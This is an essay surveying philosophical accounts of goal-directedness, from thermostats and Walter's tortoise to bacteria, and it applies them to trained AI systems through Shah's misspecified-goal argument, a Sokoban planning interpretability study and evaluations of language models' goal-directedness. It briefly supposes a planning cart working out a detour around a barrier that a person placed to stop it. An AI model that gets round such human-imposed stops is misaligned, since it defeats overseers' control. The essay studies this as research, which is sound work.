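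Another option is to treat having a goal as a matter of degree. An observer could rank systems by the range of disturbances they overcome. A small ridge inside the bowl would trap the marble, whereas a guinea pig kept from its hole tries to get round whatever blocks the way. A thermostat copes with an open window but not with a cut wire, and Ashby's homeostat could cope with a reversed connection. The ranking would be informative, but it wouldn't show at what point a system begins to have a goal, and Bedau thinks no purely descriptive, value-free condition will.

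### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought there was no such point. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its physical state and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as it was built to. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as having the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on them.

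One of Dennett's early examples was a chess program. Someone who knows nothing about the code can predict that the program will usually take an undefended queen, because a player who wants to win would. Someone with the complete code might need years to work out the same move by hand. For Dennett, a machine's goal is as real as any other if ascribing it gives reliable predictions that we would otherwise miss.

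Attributing a goal to an object is justified only if it helps us predict more than we already could. Dennett considered a lectern that supposedly wants to stay where it is because it believes it is in the best place in the world. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that. Likewise, saying that a marble in a bowl "wants to be at the bottom" adds nothing to what we know about bowls.

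There is a slightly better case for saying that a thermostat has a goal. If we treat it as wanting the room to be 65°F and believing that the room is at whatever temperature it senses, we can predict, without knowing what is inside it, that opening a window will barely change the average temperature. We can also predict that a lamp under the thermostat will leave the room cold, because the thermostat will "believe" that the room is warm. Both predictions hold whether the thermostat uses a metal strip or an electronic sensor. Someone who worked out the physics of each device separately might not notice what they have in common.

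Other predictions from the intentional stance are wrong or incomplete. If the window is large enough to quadruple the heat loss, we can predict from that stance only that the thermostat will keep trying. To predict that the room will settle near 61°F, we need figures for the furnace and the heat loss. If someone cuts the wire to the heater, a creature that wanted warmth might look for another source, but the thermostat just closes its contact. The design stance gives all the correct predictions without mentioning belief or desire. Anyone who knows that the device is a thermostat, what it senses and how it is set can work out what effect the window and the lamp will have.

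The Moth is a clearer test because we know its wiring. The table compares the behaviour we would expect from a cart that wants to reach the lamp with the behaviour we would expect from the circuit.

| What the experimenter does | If it wants to reach the lamp | From the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the lamp to the left | Turns left | Turns left |
| Lights two equal lamps ahead | Chooses one | Heads for the gap |
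| Puts a sheet of glass across its path | Looks for a way round | Drives into the glass and keeps pushing |
| Covers the left photocell | Turns right, as if the lamp were there | Turns right until the other cell loses the light |
| Swaps in a much brighter lamp | Approaches as before | May start to weave |

The goal gives a correct prediction in the first case and a roughly correct one in the fourth, while the wiring predicts all five. Ascribing the goal therefore adds no predictions for an engineer who has the circuit diagram, but it gives a visitor who has only watched the cart a simple way to predict many runs.

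This seems to imply that the cart has a goal for the visitor and none for the engineer, which would be strange if goals are real. Dennett answered that the pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it. He imagined Martians who could predict every physical event on Earth without thinking of people as having beliefs or desires. They could calculate each finger movement of a stockbroker ordering shares, but they would miss the fact that the same order could have gone through in countless other ways, such as by telephone or letter.

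The answer is persuasive for stockbrokers but much less so for the Moth. The cart turns to face the lamp from almost any starting angle, and the engineer doesn't miss this pattern, because the steering equation shows that facing the lamp is the only stable heading. On Dennett's test, ascribing a goal matters most when someone who knows how the parts work still can't use that knowledge to predict the whole. Braithwaite makes much the same point in his remark about learning the variancy from experience.

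The test is also easy to abuse, because anyone who can adjust both the beliefs and the desires they attribute to a machine can explain almost anything it does. They could say, for example, that the cart at the glass sheet believes it is making progress. Dennett tries to prevent this by requiring that the beliefs be ones the system *ought* to have, but someone must still judge what a cart with two photocells ought to believe.

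Bedau argues that goals can't depend on whether people take an interest in them, because undiscovered forms of life presumably have goals, and caring about a marble doesn't give it a goal. The test at least avoids this objection, because Dennett's patterns would exist even if nobody observed them.

### Found in nature or projected onto it?

Most of the philosophers who argued about the marble assumed that they knew which systems were goal-directed, and tested their definitions against that list. Okasha questions the list, which includes keeping warm, regrowing a limb, migrating and writing an article. He argues that we learn nothing about the others by understanding how one of these works. He suggests that they may have nothing in common except that they look to us as if someone were aiming at a result.

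Psychologists have good evidence that people attribute goals too easily. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. Nearly all the students described characters who chased, fought or hid from each other. But this tendency doesn't show that people are wrong every time they see a goal.

Okasha's point about variety is also too strong for part of the traditional list. The mathematics of delayed correction applies to both a light-seeking cart and a reaching hand, so an engineer who understands one feedback loop knows something about others. That mathematics doesn't help with a tadpole turning into a frog, so the feedback devices may form a real class that is much smaller than the traditional list.

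Okasha's better argument against defining goals by persistence and plasticity is that people often show neither. Someone may take up a goal, drop it after one setback and do something else. We still say that the person had a goal, apparently because of what was in their mind. Nagel had argued that we must recognise goals by behaviour, because we can't see the program inside an organism. Okasha replies that this confuses how we find out that something has a goal with what it is to have one, just as a doctor may diagnose measles from a rash although the rash isn't the disease. He thinks the most promising alternative is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour.

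Behaviour remains important evidence on this view, though persistence can be a sign of habit rather than of a goal. Okasha describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson in which a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to stop valuing that food. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing was only a habit, but if it stops, it had been pressing to get the food.

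Careful experiments can also show that an animal lacks a goal, or at least a plan, that it seemed to have. *Portia* spiders hunt by making detours around obstacles, even when this takes their prey out of sight, and they appear to study the route before they set off. Okasha reports that experiments found the spider following a simple rule instead. At each moment it chooses its direction according to whether it can see horizontal lines, and in its normal surroundings this leads it to the prey. As with Herbert, a casual observer watching its behaviour would have credited it with a plan it didn't have, and further behavioural tests corrected the mistake.

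Biologists also speak of an animal's goals when they explain why a behaviour evolved. They may write that a swallow flies south because it wants to escape the cold, without meaning that the swallow thinks this. Okasha takes such language to be mostly metaphorical, but he defends it because it conveys something that a list of the parts and their functions leaves out. A heart or a warning call has a function, but only the whole animal can have a goal, and only if its traits contribute to the same end.

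He calls this condition *unity of purpose*, and it sometimes fails. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke keeps foraging, which helps it survive. But every evening it climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps itself there, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Biologists can therefore explain both the foraging and the climbing, but not as steps towards a single goal of the ant's.

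## What more might a genuine goal require?

In Okasha's example, an ant infected by a fluke climbs its blade of grass every evening, as dependably as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature, but the climb serves the fluke. Nobody could learn that by watching the ant alone. Philosophers who find the behavioural test too weak have usually added one of three conditions. Some require an internal state that represents the end and helps cause the action. Others require that natural selection or a designer produced the behaviour to serve that end. Others require that the system itself have something to lose.

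### A state that stands for the end

Suppose one force pushes a ball north with a strength of 3 and another pushes it west with a strength of 4. The ball moves exactly as if a single force of 5 were pushing it in a direction between the two. *In Defence of Functional Analysis*, a University of Sussex report by Faith, uses a ball like this to argue that talk of goals can be accurate without explaining anything. You can predict the ball's path from the single force, but that force isn't one of the causes. If the northward push stops, the ball will veer west, and only someone who knows about the two separate forces can predict that.

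Faith thinks a goal is like the single force if nothing inside the machine corresponds to it. Another of his examples, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer that becomes hopelessly slow when more than about 35 people use it, because it spends so long switching between users that it has no time left for their work. An observer who assumed that some part counted the users and enforced a limit might search the software for the number 35, hoping to raise it, but would not find it.

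Herbert's goal of bringing cans home is like that number, because no part of Herbert represented the can's arrival. But Allen's Pathplan machine stored a target, so someone who says that Allen turned because it was heading for the far side of the room has named one of the causes of the turn.

Requiring an inner state also accounts for how a system can pursue something that doesn't exist. The state can stand for a pin that isn't there or a square with the area of a given circle, just as a shopping list can include something the shop doesn't sell.

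Faith expects evolution and learning to favour inner states of some kind. Suppose a robot must respond to a shape wherever it appears in view. A table that matches particular images to responses fails as soon as the shape shifts, because every point in the image changes. A robot with one component that responds to the shape in any position can still respond correctly. Faith's main example is a network that a Sussex team evolved to steer a camera, which hung from a frame and moved like a wheeled robot, towards a white triangle and away from a rectangle. The successful network used two light sensors, one aimed above the other. The lower sensor excited one unit and the upper sensor inhibited it, so the unit was fully active only when the camera faced the triangle's sloping edge. The camera turned on the spot until the unit became active, then moved forward.

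This is good evidence that simple machines can develop internal states that track things in the world. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the unit registered where the triangle was but didn't represent reaching it. The same unit would work equally well in a robot that fled from triangles.

A thermostat's set-point comes closer. The position of the fixed contact corresponds to 65°F even while the room is at 50°F, it helps to cause the switching, and moving it changes the temperature at which the room settles. The Moth has no such part. No single wire can stand for the end of moving towards the light, because whether the cart seeks or avoids light depends on the loop as a whole. Its operator could make it avoid light either by reversing the output of its bridge or by swapping the leads from the two photocells, but doing both would leave it seeking light. The difference between the thermostat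 and the Moth is still partly one of degree, since the contact corresponds to 65°F only because the strip bends by a particular amount.

Faith accepts that there is no principled lower limit on what counts as a representation. One could say that even the crossed wires of a Braitenberg vehicle carry a representation from the sensors to the motors. He compares this to giving the temperature of a few gas molecules in a vacuum, which is well defined but adds nothing to a description of how each molecule moves. For Faith, whether something is a representation depends on its role in producing a particular behaviour, and describing it as one becomes more useful as the system becomes more complicated.

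In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests when it becomes useful to explain behavior by wants. He considers a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. If we found that one uniform mechanism tied the position of the fly to the movement of the tongue, Bennett expects that thoughtful people would react with something like "so that's all it was" and stop explaining the movement by saying that the chameleon wants the fly. The thermostat invites the same reaction, since its set-point controls only one switch. A thirsty person can turn on a tap, ask a waiter or melt some snow, and the desire for a drink explains what these actions have in common. On this stricter view, the state that represents the goal must be able to combine with different information to produce different actions.

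Keijzer gives probably the best reply to the whole demand. He compares agency to a car's ability to drive, which comes from how the car's parts fit together and isn't found inside any one of them. The ability to reach a distant end might likewise belong to the whole system of brain, body and surroundings. Keijzer rejects the picture in which an inner state with the content "John wants to drink some water" produces the outcome "John drinks some water", much as a compact disc produces sound.

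This works well for goals that never change, such as keeping one's balance, but less well for goals that a sentence can change. If someone asks a friend to buy milk instead of bread, the friend walks down the same street with the same legs and skills but comes back with something different. Something inside the friend must account for this, even if it is spread over much of the brain. Keijzer allows that one could interpret some large-scale features of his own account as representations, but he thinks the argument over the word would then be a "relatively harmless verbal quibble".

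### What the behaviour is for

In the 1970s, Larry Wright defined goal-directed behaviour by its causes. On his account, an animal does something for the sake of an end if the action tends to bring about that end and the animal does it *because* of that tendency. A rat that presses a lever because pressing has produced food meets this definition. The tendency exists before the press, so a future meal doesn't have to cause a present movement. Nissen, in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*, denies that this removes the threat of backward causation. He also objects that Wright can't account for some behaviour directed at impossible goals. No ruler-and-compass construction tends to square the circle, so nobody can have drawn one because of that tendency.

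Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) relies more fully on history. Roughly, a thing can have a *proper function* in two ways. First, it may be a copy of earlier things and exist partly because they had a certain effect. A heart's proper function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped to spread the genes for hearts by pumping blood. Second, something that already has a function may have produced the thing as its way of carrying out that function. Millikan calls functions of this second kind *derived*, and tools and machines can have them.

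The great advantage of this account is that it explains how something can fail at its purpose. A broken can opener is still for opening cans, so its purpose can't be identified from its present abilities alone. The thermostat with a lamp underneath it passes the behavioural test, but by the historical test it is failing at its purpose, because people make thermostats to keep rooms warm. By the same historical test, the infected ant's climbing is for the fluke's reproduction, because natural selection favoured flukes that made ants climb.

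But a can opener has a function without having a goal. It does nothing to get a can open when it's left in a drawer. A historical account of goals therefore has to add something about behaviour, perhaps that the thing acts and corrects itself. History can then determine which of several possible ends the behaviour is for.

Where a designed robot's goal came from and whose goal it is seem to be separate questions. Jonathan Connell, who built Herbert, gave the robot its goal of fetching cans. On Millikan's account, fetching cans is still Herbert's function, in the same sense that pumping is the heart's. The function depends on how Herbert originated, so Herbert would presumably keep it even if Connell changed his mind. Anyone who says that a goal from outside can never be a robot's own has to explain why natural selection can give an animal goals of its own. They might answer that a designer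 has an intention and natural selection doesn't. That is a real difference, but it is hard to see why a goal would be more an animal's own because nobody intended it.

Robots that evolve complicate the matter. Faith describes an experiment in which Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved a controller for a small wheeled robot. They scored each controller on how much the robot moved and how well it avoided obstacles. The score didn't count visits to the charging area, but the robot needed them to keep moving. In the fittest controller, one unit's activity tracked the robot's distance from the charger and peaked when the robot arrived. Under Millikan's first condition, this unit seems to have the function of helping the robot return to the charger, if the controller descended from others that did well because they did this. The experimenters set up a world in which charging helped a robot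 score well, but nobody designed the unit to help with charging.

Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* describes the familiar objection that the historical account can't cover thoughts about things that played no part in our evolution, such as renewing a passport. Millikan's derived functions offer an answer. If the function of some brain mechanism is to produce new aims that suit new circumstances, each aim can derive its function from the mechanism.

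The harder case is an accidental duplicate. Millikan asks the reader to imagine that scattered molecules come together by chance to form an exact double of the reader. The double has no ancestors and no maker. She accepts that its heart isn't for pumping blood, and that when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose. She thinks people who feel sure that it has one are like people who mistake fool's gold for gold, because the double has all the signs of purpose but lacks what normally produces them. She adds that nothing nearly as complex as a person has ever come about this way.

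The comparison with fool's gold is weaker than it looks, because a chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by testing a sample, but no test on the double could distinguish it from the original. Some categories do depend on origin alone. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, although it would buy the same goods. But that doesn't show that wanting is such a category. If the double gets thirsty, it will look for water, try the kitchen if the bathroom tap is dry, and stop when it has drunk enough. If the original did this, we would say it wanted water. It would be strange if that explanation failed for the double because of something that happened, or didn't happen, before it existed.

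### Something to lose

In 1952, according to Sachs (2022), the philosopher Hans Jonas first objected that Wiener and his colleagues had confused carrying out a purpose with having one. A torpedo that steers towards a ship carries out the purpose of whoever fired it. Jonas thought that something that senses, moves and uses feedback has no purpose of its own unless it also has needs, which he traced to metabolism. A machine exists even when it is switched off, but an animal has to keep taking in material and energy to go on existing, so what it does matters to it.

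In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) connect Jonas's argument with a theory from biology. Immanuel Kant held that we can't make sense of living things without thinking of them as having purposes, but can't know what lies behind this appearance. Many later biologists spoke of living things only "as if" they had purposes. Weber and Varela argue that the purposes are real. A living cell continually makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Biologists in this tradition call this *autopoiesis*, or self-production. In doing so, the cell establishes an identity that it has to maintain, and things in its surroundings become good or bad for it.

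The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, a convenient test case, swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. Its receptors adapt over a few seconds, so they respond to whether the concentration of a sugar is rising or falling. While the concentration rises, the bacterium tumbles less often, so it drifts towards the source. It has no part that registers where the source is. Its steering is about as simple as that of Walter's tortoise, which also reached its target by searching again and again. For Weber and Varela, the difference is that the bacterium uses the sugar to rebuild the body that does the swimming.

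Any theory that bases goals on staying alive has trouble explaining a hunger striker. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, offer a version that can accommodate one, because it requires a way of behaving, as well as a body, to maintain itself. They start with habits. Repeating a habit strengthens the connections and muscles that make it likely to happen again. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person. But an animal with a nervous system has many habits that support or interfere with one another, and together they form an identity that some actions strengthen and others damage. A hunger striker could be preserving such an identity while the body starves.

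Barandiaran and Rama connect this identity to particular actions through a hierarchy of goals. In their example, someone at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite kind of glass. They look in the fridge and the pantry, try a shop, find the drink at a café, and then go back for the glass. If every attempt had failed, they might have settled for something else that served the goal behind wanting ginger ale, such as feeling at ease with the other guests.

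They don't think that a goal can simply be the state in which a system settles. If it were, no system could ever fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They require three things of behaviour instead:

- **Initiation:** the goal shapes the behaviour from its start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note on a walk wasn't walking in order to find it.
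- **Modulation:** the agent would compensate for disturbances or find another way round an obstacle.
- **Termination:** success leads on to something else, and failure leads to another attempt, a different method or giving up.

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on a mistake that babies make at about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in one place several times, and the baby finds it there. The adult then hides it in a second place while the baby watches. If a few seconds pass before the baby can search, it often reaches for the first place again. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between the habit of reaching one way and the goal of getting the toy. Babies look at the people around them more after a mistaken search, which suggests that they notice something has gone wrong. This is fair evidence that the baby was trying to get the toy, but it doesn't show that the goal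 depends on self-maintenance. A baby with an inner representation of the toy should be surprised too.

The same difficulty affects what the theory implies about robots. Barandiaran and Rama point out that a robot that halts at the end of a task may only have run through a list of operations, and may be indifferent to what an observer calls success. But a programmer could give a robot ranked goals, so that it tries the shop when the fridge is empty and accepts iced tea when the shop is closed. As far as anyone could observe, that robot could meet all three requirements. Barandiaran and Rama would still call it goal-directed but not genuinely teleological, because its designer or user supplied its ends. So the requirement of self-maintenance, rather than those three, excludes robots.

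A battery wouldn't meet that requirement. When the battery in Walter's tortoise ran down, the tortoise stopped, but someone could recharge it a week later and have the same tortoise. Fitting a robot with a bomb that goes off when it fails wouldn't help either, since this would change what follows a failure without changing how the robot acts. Defenders of the theory can answer that the risk has to come from the way the system keeps itself going. But a candle flame also keeps itself going, and it has no goals. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish living things from such simple cases on the grounds that living things make their own parts. Each refinement brings the condition closer to a description of life, and a critic may wonder whether it explains why living things have goals or just restates that they do.

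The sensorimotor version may be easier for machines to meet. In principle, a robot without a metabolism could develop a set of habits that survived only through use and that it could lose by behaving badly. In 2014, Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a simple form of this in a robot whose patterns of sensing and movement grew stronger with repetition and faded with disuse. By their own standard, a few such habits fall far short of an identity.

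Jonas also relied on the fact that we are alive and know purpose from within. Sachs thinks that scientists should be very careful with this argument or avoid it, since they can describe how an organism maintains itself without appealing to inner experience. That seems right for deciding whether bacteria have goals, because we have no access to any experience they might have.

### Six cases compared

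The table applies the behavioural test and the three further conditions to four machines, a bacterium and a person. The historical column assumes that the thing already behaves in a goal-directed way.

| Case | Behaviour | Inner representation | History | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes: keeps its strip at 65°F | Borderline: the contact's position | Yes, from its maker: a warm room | No |
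| Moth | Yes: turns until its cells receive equal light | No | Yes, from its builders: steering by light | No |
| Homeostat | Yes: keeps its needles in range, even after a reversed connection | Borderline: the limits set by its relays | Yes, from Ashby: finding stable settings | No |
| Herbert | Probably: brings cans home, but completed only one full run | No | Yes, from its designers: collecting cans | No |
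| Bacterium | Yes: moves towards certain chemicals | No | Yes, from natural selection: finding food | Yes for Weber and Varela; probably not on the sensorimotor version |
| Person | Usually, though people also give up | Yes | Yes, from natural selection and learning | Yes |

Only the person passes every test without argument. All the machines pass the behavioural and historical tests. The two borderline cases fail the representation test on the stricter view that Bennett's chameleon suggests, which leaves only the person. Only the living things pass the self-maintenance test, so the bacterium passes and the thermostat fails, even though the thermostat has the better claim to a representation. An accidental duplicate of the person would pass every test except the historical one.

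Something may have a goal under several tests, but which goal it has may depend on the test. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also gathers around some chemicals it can't use, such as D-fucose, which resembles a sugar it can use. Under the behavioural test, fucose is as much a goal as food is. Under the historical test, the bacterium's goal is food, and gathering around fucose is a mistake. Weber and Varela can also call it a mistake, but their reason would be that fucose does nothing to keep this bacterium alive, regardless of what its ancestors ate.

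People on all sides of this dispute can agree on the facts of these cases. An engineer can find out whether a machine has a set-point, a historian can find out who built it and why, and a biologist can find out whether a cell makes its own membrane. After that, whether a thermostat *really* has a goal is mostly a question about the word. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* suggests that the everyday idea of goal-directedness is closely connected with belief and desire, which may be why people hesitate over thermostats. Millikan herself has called it "quite pointless" to argue over the one correct analysis of "function", but she insists that it matters how clear and useful different notions of function are, and the same approach suits "goal".

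Some of the disagreement is about more than the word "goal", because the tests support different predictions. If we know that a machine has a changeable state representing its goal, we can expect to redirect the machine by changing that state. If we know only what it was built for, we can tell when it has gone wrong but not what it will do next. If we have only seen it approach lamps, we can't safely assume that it will look for a way around a sheet of glass.

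The theorists also make general claims that could turn out to be false. Faith predicts that evolved and trained systems will tend to develop inner states that their behaviour depends on. Millikan holds that complicated goal-directed things in the actual world always have the right kind of history. Defenders of self-maintenance could also predict that no machine without a stake in its own survival will adjust, change its methods and give up as flexibly as an animal does. A robot that did this would then be evidence against their theory. But if they would reply that the robot was goal-directed but not teleological, its behaviour could never count against the theory.

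## What does this tell us about goals in trained AI systems?

A neural network is also a machine made of parts without goals. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. A large language model has billions of these weights. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets their values by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction improves the network's score on some task. The trained network may behave as though it were pursuing a goal, but someone reading its weights would see only numbers.

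Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, took up the question of goals because a well-known argument about AI risk depends on it. Rohin Shah calls it the misspecified goal argument in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. According to this argument, very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, so if those goals differ even slightly from what people want, the systems will work against people. The argument applies only to systems that have goals and plan how to reach them, and it isn't obvious that training produces such systems.

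### Steering and planning

Suppose two networks have each learned to drive a cart to the exit of a warehouse. The first has learned a set of responses, such as turning left at a red door. The second stores the location of the exit, predicts where each route would lead, and takes one that leads to the exit. As long as the warehouse stays as it was during training, both carts reach the exit every time.

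The two carts behave differently once something changes. If someone repaints the doors, only the first cart gets lost. If someone blocks the usual aisle, the first may push against the barrier, as Wiener's Moth would push against a sheet of glass, while the second works out a detour. The detour is useful if the barrier is a fallen box, but dangerous if a person put it there to stop the cart.

An engineer would also have to correct the two carts in different ways. The engineer might be able to send the second cart somewhere else just by changing its stored location. The first cart stores no location, so the engineer would have to retrain its responses, probably without knowing in advance which ones mattered.

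### Shah's argument about utility

Much of the early debate was about whether mathematics could show that advanced AI will have goals. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. According to *coherence arguments*, anyone whose choices don't fit some utility function can be led into a pointless loss. Suppose someone would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea. They can end up back with tea and three pennies poorer. A very capable AI presumably wouldn't make such mistakes, so some people concluded that it would maximise a utility function and therefore pursue goals.

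The second step doesn't follow, according to Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Take any machine, let $h$ be everything that has happened to it so far, and let $a$ be an action it could take next. Then define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the machine would do } a \text{ after } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For any machine, we can write a utility function that gives it the highest possible score at every step for doing whatever it does. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function, and so does a stone. We therefore learn nothing about a system's goals from the fact that some utility function fits its behaviour. In 1950, Taylor made a similar objection to the cyberneticians' definition of a goal.

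*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that the argument is technically sound but looks for a closer connection between utility and goals. Shah's utility function is a list of everything the machine does, so it is no simpler than the behaviour it describes. A short utility function that predicts a lot of behaviour would be much more informative. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) also finds Shah broadly right, but considers the issue more complicated than Shah suggests. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes systems towards pursuing goals, even if it doesn't guarantee that they will.

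Training may supply what the mathematics lacks. A training program that scores a network by the outcomes it brings about will tend to remove habits that waste effort, such as going round in circles. This is a good reason to expect networks that are effective at reaching outcomes, but it doesn't show whether a particular network plans or has just learned a large set of useful responses.

Researchers in this debate repeatedly discussed five properties of goal-directedness. First, a definition should count only some utility functions as goals, or describe goals in another way. Second, knowing a system's goal should help us predict what it does, and should help more when the system is more goal-directed. Third, the system should adapt when its surroundings change. Fourth, it should take account of effects far in the future, a condition that is common in writing on alignment but rare elsewhere.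 Fifth, it should be competent at reaching its goal, though researchers disagree about how competent it has to be before we can say it has one.

### A network that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by *reinforcement learning*, in which a training program rewarded it for good results, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The network had practised for 250 million moves on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes and four targets. Its designers had given it no planner and no separate model for predicting what its moves would do. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time before moving, but complicated rules of thumb could have produced that improvement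 without planning.

The researchers proposed three conditions for planning. The network must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does.

Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers, to use those numbers to predict from which direction the player will next step onto a square, if ever, and in which direction a box will next leave it, if ever. Each probe had only 160 adjustable values, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle by itself. Probes given the plain board instead of the network's numbers did much worse.

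Across the whole board, the answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the network started on an obvious route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked, and formed a longer one. When the researchers kept the player still for five moves, the routes improved over the extra rounds of computation. Maja Matarić designed her robot Toto to find routes in a similar way, by spreading a signal outwards from its destination, but nobody designed the network's method.

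A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the numbers inside the network. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the numbers for squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random patterns of similar size.

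| What they redirected | Pattern added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Each figure averages five repeats on 200 levels (25 designs in eight orientations). The random results varied a lot between repeats, but the trained patterns did much better overall. This is strong evidence that the network acts on the routes the researchers decoded. The evidence that it *evaluates* them is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples of the network changing its route.

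The researchers changed the network's plan but not its goal. The network still pushed the boxes onto the targets, but by a longer route. The targets were visible on the board, so the network didn't need to store their locations. Its tendency to bring boxes to targets may belong to the planning process as a whole, much as seeking light belonged to the Moth's whole circuit. So a system can plan without a separate goal that an engineer could find and replace.

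The plans were also easier to find because the network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network that played Sokoban, and in one that played a small version of Pac-Man. They left open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

### Language models that are told their goal

A language model usually gets its goal in words, so researchers can ask how far it puts its abilities to use in reaching that goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness in this way to separate it from ability. A weak model that does its best should score higher than a strong one that does a careless job. Their measure is

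$$GD=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of choosing at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated 10,000 choices by a builder that made errors as large as the model's and always picked the two blocks it judged tallest. Suppose random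 towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17.5 and the model's 16.5. The model's score is then its 1.5-centimetre gain over random towers divided by the simulated builder's 2.5-centimetre gain, or 0.6.

In tests run in March and April 2025, most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic scored below 1, the score for full use of their abilities, on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built poorly matched towers anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, including one close to the philosophers' old test of persistence, in which a tower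 fell and the model could rebuild it or give up.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still did much worse than its measuring ability allowed.

A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals, because the score covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The models tested are several generations old, so the method is more useful than the ranking.

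In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal representations. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to move through a grid to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of its steps were on a shortest path, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence that the model wasn't just following a simple habit, such as always heading up and to the right.

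When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken steps went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games and that this association competed with its instructions.

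They also trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from activity inside the model. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. About 58 per cent of the model's mistaken steps would have been correct on the reconstructed grid, so some apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been errors about where things were. Some of those steps must fit the reconstructed grid by luck, because two of the four directions are often equally good. The real grid also predicted the model's steps slightly better than the reconstructed one, with an accuracy of about 87 per cent compared with 83.

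The researchers could also decode some of the model's upcoming steps. After the model had finished reasoning, they predicted its next step correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Their best decoder for longer sequences got all of the first five steps right in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent by guessing.

Unlike the Sokoban study, this one didn't establish that the decoded information controls what the model does. Information can be decoded from a model's activity even if the model doesn't use it to make choices. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a version of the grid in which the goal or the model's own position had moved. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where they had decoded the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only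 when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

### Can anyone measure a goal?

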